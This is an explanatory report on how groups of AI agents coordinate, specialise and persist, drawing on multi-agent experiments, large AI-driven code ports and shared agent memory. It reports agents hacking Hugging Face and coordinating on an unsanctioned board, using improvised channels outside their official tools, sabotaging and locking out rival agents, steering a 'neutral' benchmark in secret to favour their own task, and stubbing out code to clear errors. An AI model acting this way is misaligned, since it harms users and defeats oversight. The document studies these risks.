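# Coordination, specialisation and persistence in groups of AI agents, and the wider risks they enable

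## What coordination, specialisation and persistence mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It checks the state of its task, picks an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or its budget runs out. Developers at first mostly ran agents one at a time, but they now also run them in groups, from a handful to thousands, whose members can affect one another's work.

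Three abilities distinguish a group of AI agents from a collection of separate ones. Its members can adjust to what the others have found or plan to do (coordination), take on different kinds of work (specialisation), and leave behind results that outlast them (persistence). Any office depends on all three, and companies build agent groups to get them. Safety researchers worry that the same abilities let a group do dangerous things that no member could do alone. A concrete case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, according to a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

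Numbers alone also help, since a thousand agents that never communicate will succeed at more things than one agent will. Attributing a harm or a success to coordination therefore requires definitions that can be checked against a log and a fair comparison with agents that do not coordinate.

### What a group consists of

*Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an agent as a model plus instructions, tools and permissions. Many agents can therefore use the same model, and those in a group are often copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far.

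A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average somewhat less than an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. When a task is too long for the window, the agent has to drop or summarise its earlier work, and it can lose track of something it established an hour before. The token budget is a separate limit on the total number of tokens that an agent or a group may use on a task, so an agent can fill its context window with most of its budget unused. Computing costs rise with the number of tokens, so the budget is also a rough measure of expense.

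A group of agents can work through more text than fits in one agent's context window. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work, can hand pieces of a task to subagents, the agents that carry it out, and each subagent starts with a fresh window. Suppose ten subagents each read 150,000 tokens of documents and return a 1,000-token summary. The orchestrator then reads 10,000 tokens instead of 1.5 million, but its work depends on the summaries being accurate. Not every group has an orchestrator. Exame reports that in agent teams, an experimental feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the members message each other directly and work from a common task list, each with its own context.

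That task list is a shared store, meaning any place that several agents can read and write. Code repositories and forums are also shared stores, and so is any folder that two agents can both read and write, even if nobody intended it to be one. Developers run agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, to keep them away from other systems and the internet. But two agents in separate sandboxes can still exchange information if both sandboxes give access to the same folder.

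### Three abilities that leave traces

Coordination means that agents adjust what they do to what other agents know, do or plan. It appears in the logs as a change in behaviour. For example, agent A posts that a software library is broken, and agent B reads the post and stops using the library. Messages alone are weak evidence of coordination, since agents can post often and still act as they would have without the posts. The cleanest check is to rerun agent B without the post and see whether it behaves differently. If reruns are too expensive, an investigator can count duplicated work, which should fall once agents act on each other's notes.

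Specialisation means that agents take on different kinds of work. Researchers can detect it by sorting each agent's actions by type (searching, coding, testing, handing out tasks) and testing whether the mix varies between agents by more than chance. A developer may have assigned the roles, or the agents may have settled into them. Only roles that agents settle into are evidence of what a model does unprompted, and these can arise even among identical copies, because the copies have read different things. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* gives an example from the Hugging Face case, where one agent issued hundreds of assignments and the recipients often delegated further.

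Persistence means that work, knowledge or roles last beyond one agent's run. It takes several forms, which differ in what someone would have to do to end them.

The simplest form of persistence is a saved note. An agent writes what it found to a file, and its run ends. Later another agent, perhaps the same model with an empty context window, reads the file and continues the work. Nothing runs in between, and deleting the file ends the persistence.

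An agent can also persist as a process that keeps running. OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT, take on continuing responsibilities and work in the background. Such an agent may keep few notes or none, and wiping its files might not stop it, so someone has to shut down the process.

A group can also continue while its members come and go. A new agent finds the store, learns from it what the project is and which jobs are vacant, and takes one up, so stopping one agent achieves little. Even stopping all of them may not be enough if the store survives and the developer later starts new agents that can reach it. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* summarises a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which three "agent civilizations" followed one another inside OpenAI's training runs over three months, each rebuilt from traces of the one before. This kind of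 continuity requires only a store and a supply of new agents that read it before they act, so "civilization" is a stronger word than the idea needs.

Two other uses of the word "persistence" cause confusion. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI writes of agents that persist across tasks, but elsewhere it uses "persistence" to describe models that work for a long time and rarely give up. "Refusal to stop" is a better name for that trait, because an agent can have it without leaving anything behind. Security engineers use "persistence" to mean that an intruder keeps access to a machine after a restart or a password change.

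### Enabling capabilities

An enabling capability is an ability that may do no harm by itself but extends what harmful abilities can achieve. For example, an agent that can almost write a working attack program might gain a great deal from remembering its failed attempts, while an agent that is nowhere near writing one gains little. An enabling capability is therefore hard to score on its own, because the danger it adds depends on what else the agent can do.

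Usage of these terms varies, and risk frameworks also classify the abilities differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats collusion between agents as a separate risk, alongside cyber offence and self-replication, but puts the build-up of an agent's memory and tools under uncontrolled AI research and development. OpenAI holds that communication between agents can create risk but is not a problem in itself. Its blog post on the Hugging Face incident, quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, called its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards prevent it. That wording puts collaboration on a par with raw ability as a condition of the harm.

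These choices matter in practice because testers tend to test what the framework lists. Liu and colleagues define collusion as agents using deceptive strategies to obtain money or sensitive information illegally. A test based on that definition would miss agents that cooperate openly on something nobody should do.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* how a group of AI systems could have dangerous abilities that its members lack. They observe that some of a single system's limitations help to keep it safe. A program that only predicts the properties of molecules cannot run a laboratory, and a system with no long-term memory cannot carry out a plan that takes weeks. When systems are combined, one may make up for another's limitations. In their example, one tool plans research, another predicts molecular properties and a third synthesises chemicals.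 Together, the tools form a cycle of testing and revision that could design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could produce alone. They take another example from reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward. An "actor" that chooses actions without looking ahead and a "critic" that only evaluates can together plan over the long term.

Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a whole exhibits it but none of its parts does. For example, a termite colony builds a mound that a single termite may be unable to build. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from accumulation, in which more parts give more of the same. They also suspect that AI agents could develop collective abilities more easily than insects, since agents can copy themselves, share information and update their behaviour. *New Report*, a summary from the publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation,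 points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Such tests would miss any ability that emerges only in a group.

The argument was speculative when it appeared, as its proponents acknowledged. Emergent agency was the only topic in their report without a case study, and in February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among agents that run on language models. The argument is also partly out of date, because the models behind the agents of 2026 are not narrow. A single model can plan research, discuss chemistry and write code, so a group has less narrowness to overcome. The argument is now strongest on memory and long-term planning, which are still limited because every agent has a finite context window.

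The definition also doesn't specify how long an agent is to be "viewed individually". An agent that fails at a task in an hour might succeed in a month, so a group that succeeds in an hour doesn't clearly have an ability that the agent lacks. Any claim of emergence therefore needs to state a time limit.

### How developers train models to work together

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. In the older set-up the model works alone, but in multi-agent training it shares its environment with other agents and has a tool for messaging them, and the training encourages the agents to reach objectives together. Noam Brown, who speaks for OpenAI on this work, described multi-agent training this way in interviews that the newsletter Understanding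 AI reported on. OpenAI says its frontier models learn to communicate through a specific collaboration tool, which lets a model decide to launch a small number of subagents, delegate parts of the task to them and exchange information with them.

The Decoder's *What comes after o1* reported that OpenAI was recruiting for a multi-agent team in 2024, when Brown called the approach "a path to even better AI reasoning". In June 2025 he still compared AI systems to cavemen because each worked in isolation. He later said that models that had learned to reason alone worked poorly in groups because messages from other models distracted them. Brown attributes the improvement since then mainly to more general and more powerful models. He has not said what else OpenAI changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the new behaviour comes from deliberate training.

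The effects seem to extend beyond the official collaboration tool. OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning from training and found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels while the tool was off. An agent would write notes into shared infrastructure, often just as external memory. Another agent would find the notes, infer that other agents were present, and use the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Persistent notes can therefore lead to unplanned coordination. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from practice with the official tool. This is plausible, but a proper test would need a comparable model without the multi-agent training.

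### Coordination gain

When a group succeeds where one agent fails, its members may have worked together well, or the group may just have had more tries. An independent baseline, which uses the same number of agents or the same computing budget without communication, helps distinguish these explanations. The coordination gain is the communicating group's result divided by the baseline's result at equal total budget. A gain of 1 means communication made no difference, and a gain below 1 means it made the result worse.

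Adding agents can greatly raise the chance of success even if they never communicate. If one agent completes a task 5% of the time, the chance that 45 independent agents all fail is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.10, so at least one succeeds about 90% of the time. Suppose that 45 agents that do communicate also succeed 90% of the time. Their success rate is eighteen times that of a single agent, but the coordination gain is 1 because the same number of independent agents do equally well. The whole improvement is accumulation in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

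Sharing starts to matter when steps build on one another. For example, a task might require three discoveries in order, where each attempt at a discovery succeeds with probability 0.1. If each of the 45 agents makes one attempt at the first discovery, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁵, about 0.991. A successful agent posts the discovery to the shared store, and all 45 use it to attempt the second, then do the same for the third. The group completes all three with probability 0.991³, about 97%, and makes at most 135 attempts.

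Each independent agent has to make all three discoveries itself. If it gets one try at each and stops when it fails, its chance of completing the chain is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Most agents fail on the first try, so the average agent uses only 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 attempts, and the 135 attempts are enough for about 122 agents. The chance that at least one of them completes the chain is 1 − 0.999¹²², or roughly 12%. The coordination gain is about 8.5. About 12 of the 122 agents make the first discovery, and about one also makes the second, but their findings are lost when their runs end.

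The 8.5 is easy to overinterpret because the independent agents in the example are badly organised, quitting at the first failure. If they kept trying and each remembered its own finds, the baseline would be very different.

| Arrangement | Attempts | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 45 agents that share every discovery | at most 135 | 97% |
| 122 independent agents, one try at each discovery | about 135 on average | 12% |
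| 9 independent agents, up to 15 attempts each, each keeping its own finds | at most 135 | 84% |
| 1 agent that keeps its own finds | at most 135 | over 99.9% |

The coordination gain drops to about 1.2 against the nine patient agents and to just below 1 against the single patient agent. The sharing group's advantage over the 122 was that it could carry finds from one attempt to the next, and an agent with good notes can do that too. A large published gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the independent agents could run and what they could remember.

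The group's one clear remaining advantage over the patient agent is speed. The lone agent needs an average of 30 consecutive attempts, while the group needs three rounds. The lone agent must also fit those attempts into its context window or keep notes. Understanding AI describes it as an open question whether groups bring new abilities or only deliver existing ones sooner, and controlled comparisons of groups and single agents have had mixed results. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a faster group can meet deadlines that a slower agent would miss. For example, a password that expires in a week is useless to an intruder who needs a month to use it.

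### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots. Communication doesn't help if every copy has the same blind spot. Suppose a model has a 5% success rate because it can solve only 10% of tasks, and solves those half the time. Then 45 copies would succeed on about 10% of tasks, rather than the 90% calculated by assuming independence.

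Sharing also uses part of the group's token budget, because agents have to write posts and read them. If the group in the three-step example used half its budget that way, it would have about 22 attempts per discovery instead of 45, and its chance of completing the chain would fall from 97% to about 73%. Procedure can take up agents' time too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a trial in which 50 agents had three hours to build a colony in a video game, and four of them took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of bone meal. Economists model losses of this general kind with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In the usual form of the model, *N* workers do the work of *N* to the power λ. At λ = 1 nothing is wasted, and at λ = 0.5 a hundred workers do the work of ten. Toby Ord, a researcher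 at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of one recent OpenAI model, in line with estimates for human teams.

The three-step example assumes that every posted discovery is true. If one in five is false and other agents build on it without checking, the chance of completing the chain drops to about 50%. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors which are tolerable in isolation could compound across a network of agents. In the game trials, when a fault in a tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, agents on one team diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several on the other team concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. How much false reports matter depends on the domain. Trying a password quickly shows whether it works, but many readers can miss a wrong step in a long argument. The 90% figure for independent agents also depends on checking, since one success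 among 45 answers is little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct.

Last, the independent agents must actually be independent. Given what OpenAI found in its training runs, an experimenter can't assume they are just because the messaging tool is off. If agents leave notes for one another in a folder the experimenter overlooked, they will raise the baseline and make the measured gain look smaller than it is. Giving each agent separate storage prevents this, and the experimenter can check that the separation held by searching the logs for files that one agent wrote and another read.

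## Groups of agents building software in one codebase

Software is a demanding test of coordination because the parts of a program depend on one another. If one programmer changes what a function returns, any code that calls it may stop working. Groups of AI agents now manage this with the same tools that human teams have long used.

The central tool is the repository, a shared store of a program's files and the history of every change to them. To change something, a programmer first creates a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version. When the change is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main version. A reviewer who accepts the proposal merges the change. If two pull requests alter the same lines in different ways, they conflict, and someone has to work out what the combined code should be. The repository records all of this,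 so researchers can measure how a group worked without interpreting its conversations.

### Twelve hours to build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours trying to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a discussion forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the oldest, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were more recent, and Sonnet 5 was the newest.

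Anthropic also varied the prompt. In the basic version, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the last, it made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent. The changes made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a steep learning curve, and ran at speeds unsuited to human players. Anthropic's explanation is that the models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

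The quality of the games is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents coordinated. A group could divide the work perfectly and still produce a game nobody enjoys, if none of its members can tell a good game from a bad one. The repository's records are better evidence, and Anthropic drew two measures from them.

The share of pull requests merged into the main version by the end of the run fell as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, or roughly one per agent per hour. Few of these were merged. They often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running the newer models merged most of their pull requests.

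A group can reach a high merged fraction by coordinating well, but also by having its members stay out of each other's way. Anthropic used a code-sharing score to distinguish the two. For each file that an agent worked on, the score takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving each file a weight equal to the proportion that the agent wrote itself. If the agent wrote a share *p* of a file, the others wrote 1 − *p*, so the score is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the agent's files, divided by the sum of *p*. Suppose an agent worked on three files:

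| File | Share the agent wrote (*p*) | Share others wrote (1 − *p*) | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Interface | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Sum | 1.6 | | 0.34 |

The agent's score is 0.34 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.21. This is lower than the plain average of the three proportions, 0.47, because the interface file, which the agent barely worked on, gets little weight. An agent scores 0 if nobody else touches its files, and 0.95 if it only ever writes 5% of other agents' files. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each group.

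The models differed by generation. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but failed to combine their edits. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by hardly working together, with the median agent writing nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Even their sharing was only relatively high, because scores were low for all five models.

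Anthropic treats the low scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as a failure to collaborate, which is debatable. Human programmers also split programs into files with different owners so that they can work in parallel, and two files by different authors can depend heavily on each other. The score only measures who wrote the lines in each file, so it would be zero both for an agent that built something the whole game relied on and for one that built something nobody used. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that agents with subagents divided their programs into more files with shorter functions than a lone agent did. This brought the structure closer to that of the human-written originals, and on one hard task it seemed to help.

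The merged fraction also doesn't measure whether the merged changes work together. Two changes can merge without a text conflict and still break the program when it runs, for example because one relies on behaviour that the other removed. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to look for such failures in the work of independent coding agents. Agents that keep to their own files avoid text conflicts but can still cause these failures, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the merged changes worked.

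Anthropic also reports no baseline run of the experiment in which a single agent had the same total budget or in which the agents could not communicate. It compared models, group sizes and prompts only with one another, so how much coordination helped in building the games is unknown. The results do suggest that naming roles in a prompt is not enough to make a group coordinate. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) makes the compatible argument that, in shared repositories, how agents isolate, combine and check simultaneous work matters as well as how they are organised into roles.

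### Why copies of one model make the same choices

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model all started at once, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", so these agents had apparently all decided to begin by building the simplest playable version of the game.

Copies of a model that start with the same instructions and tools, and no other context, differ only through the randomness in how the model picks each token. They tend to agree about which job matters most, so each takes that job. People who join a new team have different skills and preferences, so some will want to work on the artwork and others on the database.

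This agreement can greatly reduce the number of jobs a group covers. If 30 agents face 30 equally useful jobs and someone hands out the jobs from a list, the agents cover all 30. If each agent picks at random, they cover 19 on average. If the same sensible reasoning leads 18 agents to pick one job and the other 12 choose at random among the rest, the group covers only about 11.

Agents that can communicate may still duplicate each other's work. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Agents with no way to coordinate can do worse. In another test, such agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, and they flooded it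 with automated requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Copies can also come to differ within one project. The agents in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, for example, gradually specialised without anyone assigning them roles. But dividing up the work matters most in the first hours of a project, when every copy has read little more than the same prompt.

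### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents in the game experiment had a common goal, but Anthropic also tested agents whose goals were incompatible. It asked three copies of one model to migrate the same Python program, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each one for four hours.

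With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out of the machine, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own software to keep it running. Nobody had asked them to do this. The harm came from the way the agents interacted while each tried to complete an ordinary programming task.

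Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a resolution by force, one agent locked the others out. In a resolution by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict. In the remaining episodes, the agents never resolved it.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
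| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by force that the agent later reversed |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had first won by force |

The 98% for Mythos 5 (about 118 of its 120 episodes) makes the agents' behaviour look better than it was, because it measures how each conflict ended. It includes episodes in which one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and resolved the conflict. Anthropic says its Mythos models often lock the others out before resolving a conflict productively, and that models better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force sooner.

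A truce can also fail the people who gave the instructions, even though an observer looking only for conflict would count it as a success. Many truces did end well, with agents apologising, removing their malicious code and asking a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the dispute by comparing how fast the program ran in each language. The Rust agent reasoned privately about which measures would look neutral to the others while favouring Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users got nothing from this agreement and had no say in it.

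The commentary also notes that the researchers created the conflict on purpose and gave the agents administrator rights, which ordinary users might not do. Anthropic says behaviour in real deployments inspired the design but gives no details of any case. The experiment can therefore show how such a conflict develops, but not how often one occurs.

The agents had no messaging tool, so they negotiated through text files and notes attached to code changes. OpenAI's agents also communicated through shared infrastructure during training. In the shared codebase, this workaround mostly helped, because it let agents discover that those they suspected of sabotage were following separate instructions.

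Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested a milder version of the conflict and found that it helped little if the agents knew about each other and could talk from the beginning. They gave two agents separate requests that affected the same code but could both be satisfied. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants to be able to sort it in descending order. Each agent may rewrite the same line in a way that works for its own developer but discards what the other one needs.

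The benchmark has 155 such pairs. In 85 of them the obvious solutions clash, and in the other 70 the two agents must build parts that fit together. A single agent running on Opus 4.8 that saw both requests satisfied both in 62% of the clashing pairs. When two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, the rate fell to 16%. In the pairs whose parts had to fit together, it fell from 86% to 57%. Three models from other developers showed similar drops. Telling an agent that it had a colleague made no significant difference. Giving the agents a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens.

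The agents usually messaged each other about the right things, but they read the messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then built something else. Having the two agents take turns working on the code raised the success rate to about half, but Mediratta and colleagues point out that turn-taking would be impractical for a hundred agents, because each would have to wait for the other 99.

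### The port of Bun to Rust

Migrating a program to another language can also go very well. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has about 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, so they kept having to fix memory errors. The Rust compiler catches many such errors before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents running a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to port all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

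Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which acquired it in December 2025, so his account is not independent. The Rust version is nevertheless in use. Anthropic moved Claude Code to it in June, and Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found it running inside Claude Code.

Sumner did much of the coordination before the agents wrote any code. He spent about three hours with Claude drawing up a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents then compiled a second document on how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which programmers must state in Rust but not in Zig. Sumner tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest.

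The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unsaved work. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and set up four copies, with 16 agents in each. The run then worked, with about 64 agents active at its peak.

Over the 11 days, Sumner used about 50 workflows, each a loop that handed pieces of work to agents. One agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. All of them ran on Claude, but Sumner made the reviewers behave differently by showing them only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and telling them to assume the change was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had missed, such as code that released the same memory twice.

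Once the agents had translated all the files, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's workflow grouped the errors by part of the program and divided them among the agents. At one point agents began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, which removed the errors without fixing anything. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and within a few hours the agents stopped doing this.

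The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which on Linux number about 60,000 and make some 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the old version and the new one. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six builds of Bun for different operating systems and processors, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

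The port still introduced 19 known errors, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer comparing the two texts can easily miss such errors, and adding a second reviewer with the same training may not help much.

The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He did not compare the group with a single agent, so any gain from coordination is unmeasured. Sixty-four agents working for 11 days amount to at most 704 agent-days, so a single agent working at the same pace would have needed up to roughly two years. Since most files could be translated separately, the group's main contribution was probably speed.

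### What made the port easier than the game

Sumner chose Rust. The three agents in the migration conflict did the same kind of work, but nobody had decided which language to use, and they had no authority to decide it among themselves. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Sumner was the only supervising engineer, but had created the program and knew it better than almost anyone.

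The agents also had an existing program to copy. In *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, Anthropic explains that such work suits parallel agents because the old code completely specifies what the new code must do and already comes in thousands of files that agents can translate separately. Compiler errors and failed tests become the next tasks, so agents rarely need to negotiate over what to do. A group building a new game has to write its own specification, divide up the work and decide what to do next. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, attributes the result to a motivated expert, a very strong set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens, and doubts that it would carry over to poorly engineered projects.

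If no tests exist, agents can write them. In the same guide, Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its product group Labs, used hundreds of agents to port a program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results. He also ran the entire migration three times, which would hardly be practical for a human team. He threw away the first two results and kept only the improved instructions from them.

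Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence that checking against an existing program matters more than the number of agents. They asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch, letting them run the original but not read its code. On a hard task called atlas, a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. With subagents, the program passed 77%. But a single agent reached 75%, at a fraction of the cost, when a one-sentence instruction told it to examine the original's behaviour before starting. The subagents had helped largely because they did more checking. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents added only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

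The difference between the port and the game is also relevant to which harmful tasks groups of agents might do well. Agents trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether each step worked, as they could in the port. A plan to mislead the public over many months gives slower and less certain feedback, much as designing a game does.

### A compiler and a web browser

Two other large projects had no old code to translate. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler. The work took about two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in tokens.

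Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used no orchestrator and gave the agents no way to send messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a folder in the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository software accepted only one claim and the other agent had to choose another task, so identical agents worked on different tasks. Carlini also assigned some special jobs, such as removing duplicated code and writing documentation. Each session began with an empty context window, so the agents relied on progress notes that earlier sessions had left in the repository.

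The arrangement worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, a huge program that either works or doesn't. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, both as a reference to check against and as a way to divide the task. He had GCC compile most of Linux and left only a random selection of files to the agents' compiler. Different agents received different files and so met different bugs.

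The finished compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. It still depends on GCC for one step on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces runs slower than code GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini believes the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

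Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tried a larger project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of its agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor had first given all agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, much as Carlini did. Agents held their claims too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. That corresponds to a λ between 0.23 and 0.37 in the "stepping on toes" model, well below the 0.5 to 0.7 that Toby Ord estimated for a more recent model.

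Replacing the claims with a looser system ended the waiting, but the agents then made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts, for which no agent was responsible. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried out the tasks without coordinating with one another. A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin says this solved most of the problems, and that hundreds of workers could then add to the same branch with few conflicts. He also found that more structure could hurt. Cursor removed an agent that checked and combined the others' work because it delayed them more than it helped.

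Assigned roles thus made a large difference at Cursor and very little in Anthropic's game experiment. This may be because the chief executive agent in that experiment had no power. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that it could neither cancel other agents' work nor control their budgets, whereas Cursor built its roles into the process that created and distributed tasks. That explanation fits poorly with Lin's claim that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the model or the surrounding software. He gives no measurements comparing the two arrangements and no test results for the browser, so it is hard to know how much the roles improved the product rather than the pace of work. The planners and workers still needed regular restarts with an empty context window, because over long runs they drifted from the goal or became absorbed in one part of it.

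## Agents that keep memories and run for weeks

Carlini's compiler agents relied on notes from earlier sessions, whereas Cursor's agents needed regular restarts to stay on task. Carrying something over from earlier work can therefore help or hurt an agent, and researchers can measure the effect without running several agents at once. They compare how one model does on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, when it can read records from earlier attempts and when it starts from nothing each time. Because only one agent is working in either case, a difference larger than chance would explain comes from persistence.

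Agents usually need an outside store to keep memories, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed after training. An agent that solves a hard problem on Monday has to solve it again on Tuesday unless the solution has been saved.

### How Spark stores and retrieves a lesson

Spark, made by The Memory Company, is a shared memory for AI agents. In *Smarter Together*, Tablan, Taylor and colleagues (2025) present it as an agent equivalent of the forums where programmers answer each other's questions. Programmers now ask AI many of those questions instead, so fewer answers end up where others can find them.

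After an agent finishes a task and learns how it went, it writes an entry containing a short lesson, such as a rule, a procedure or a warning about an approach that fails. According to Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) in *Learning on the Job*, each entry also has a title and a question that a future agent might ask when it needs the lesson. Spark's software then rejects malicious or low-value content. If the lesson repeats an existing one, the software adds it to the old entry as supporting evidence. It also prunes old entries, reconciles conflicting ones and writes new ones that generalise from groups of similar lessons.

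To retrieve a lesson, an agent sends a query describing its problem. Spark ranks the entries by relevance and by a trust score based on whether earlier users found them helpful. The agent then reports whether the entry it used helped, which updates the score. In the version for programmers, Spark also searches software documentation and combines everything it finds into a written recommendation. Any agent connected to the same memory can use the entries, even if it has a different user or runs on a different model.

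Companies have begun to use such systems. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes one used by selected teams at the software company SAP. By 22 July 2026, the system had processed 900 lessons that agents contributed with their users' approval. Of these, 483 produced a total of 1,144 entries and 417 produced none. Developers reviewed some of the 417 and found that almost all of those repeated knowledge that was already stored. SAP's team is still evaluating whether the entries help agents write better code.

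### A large gain for a small model

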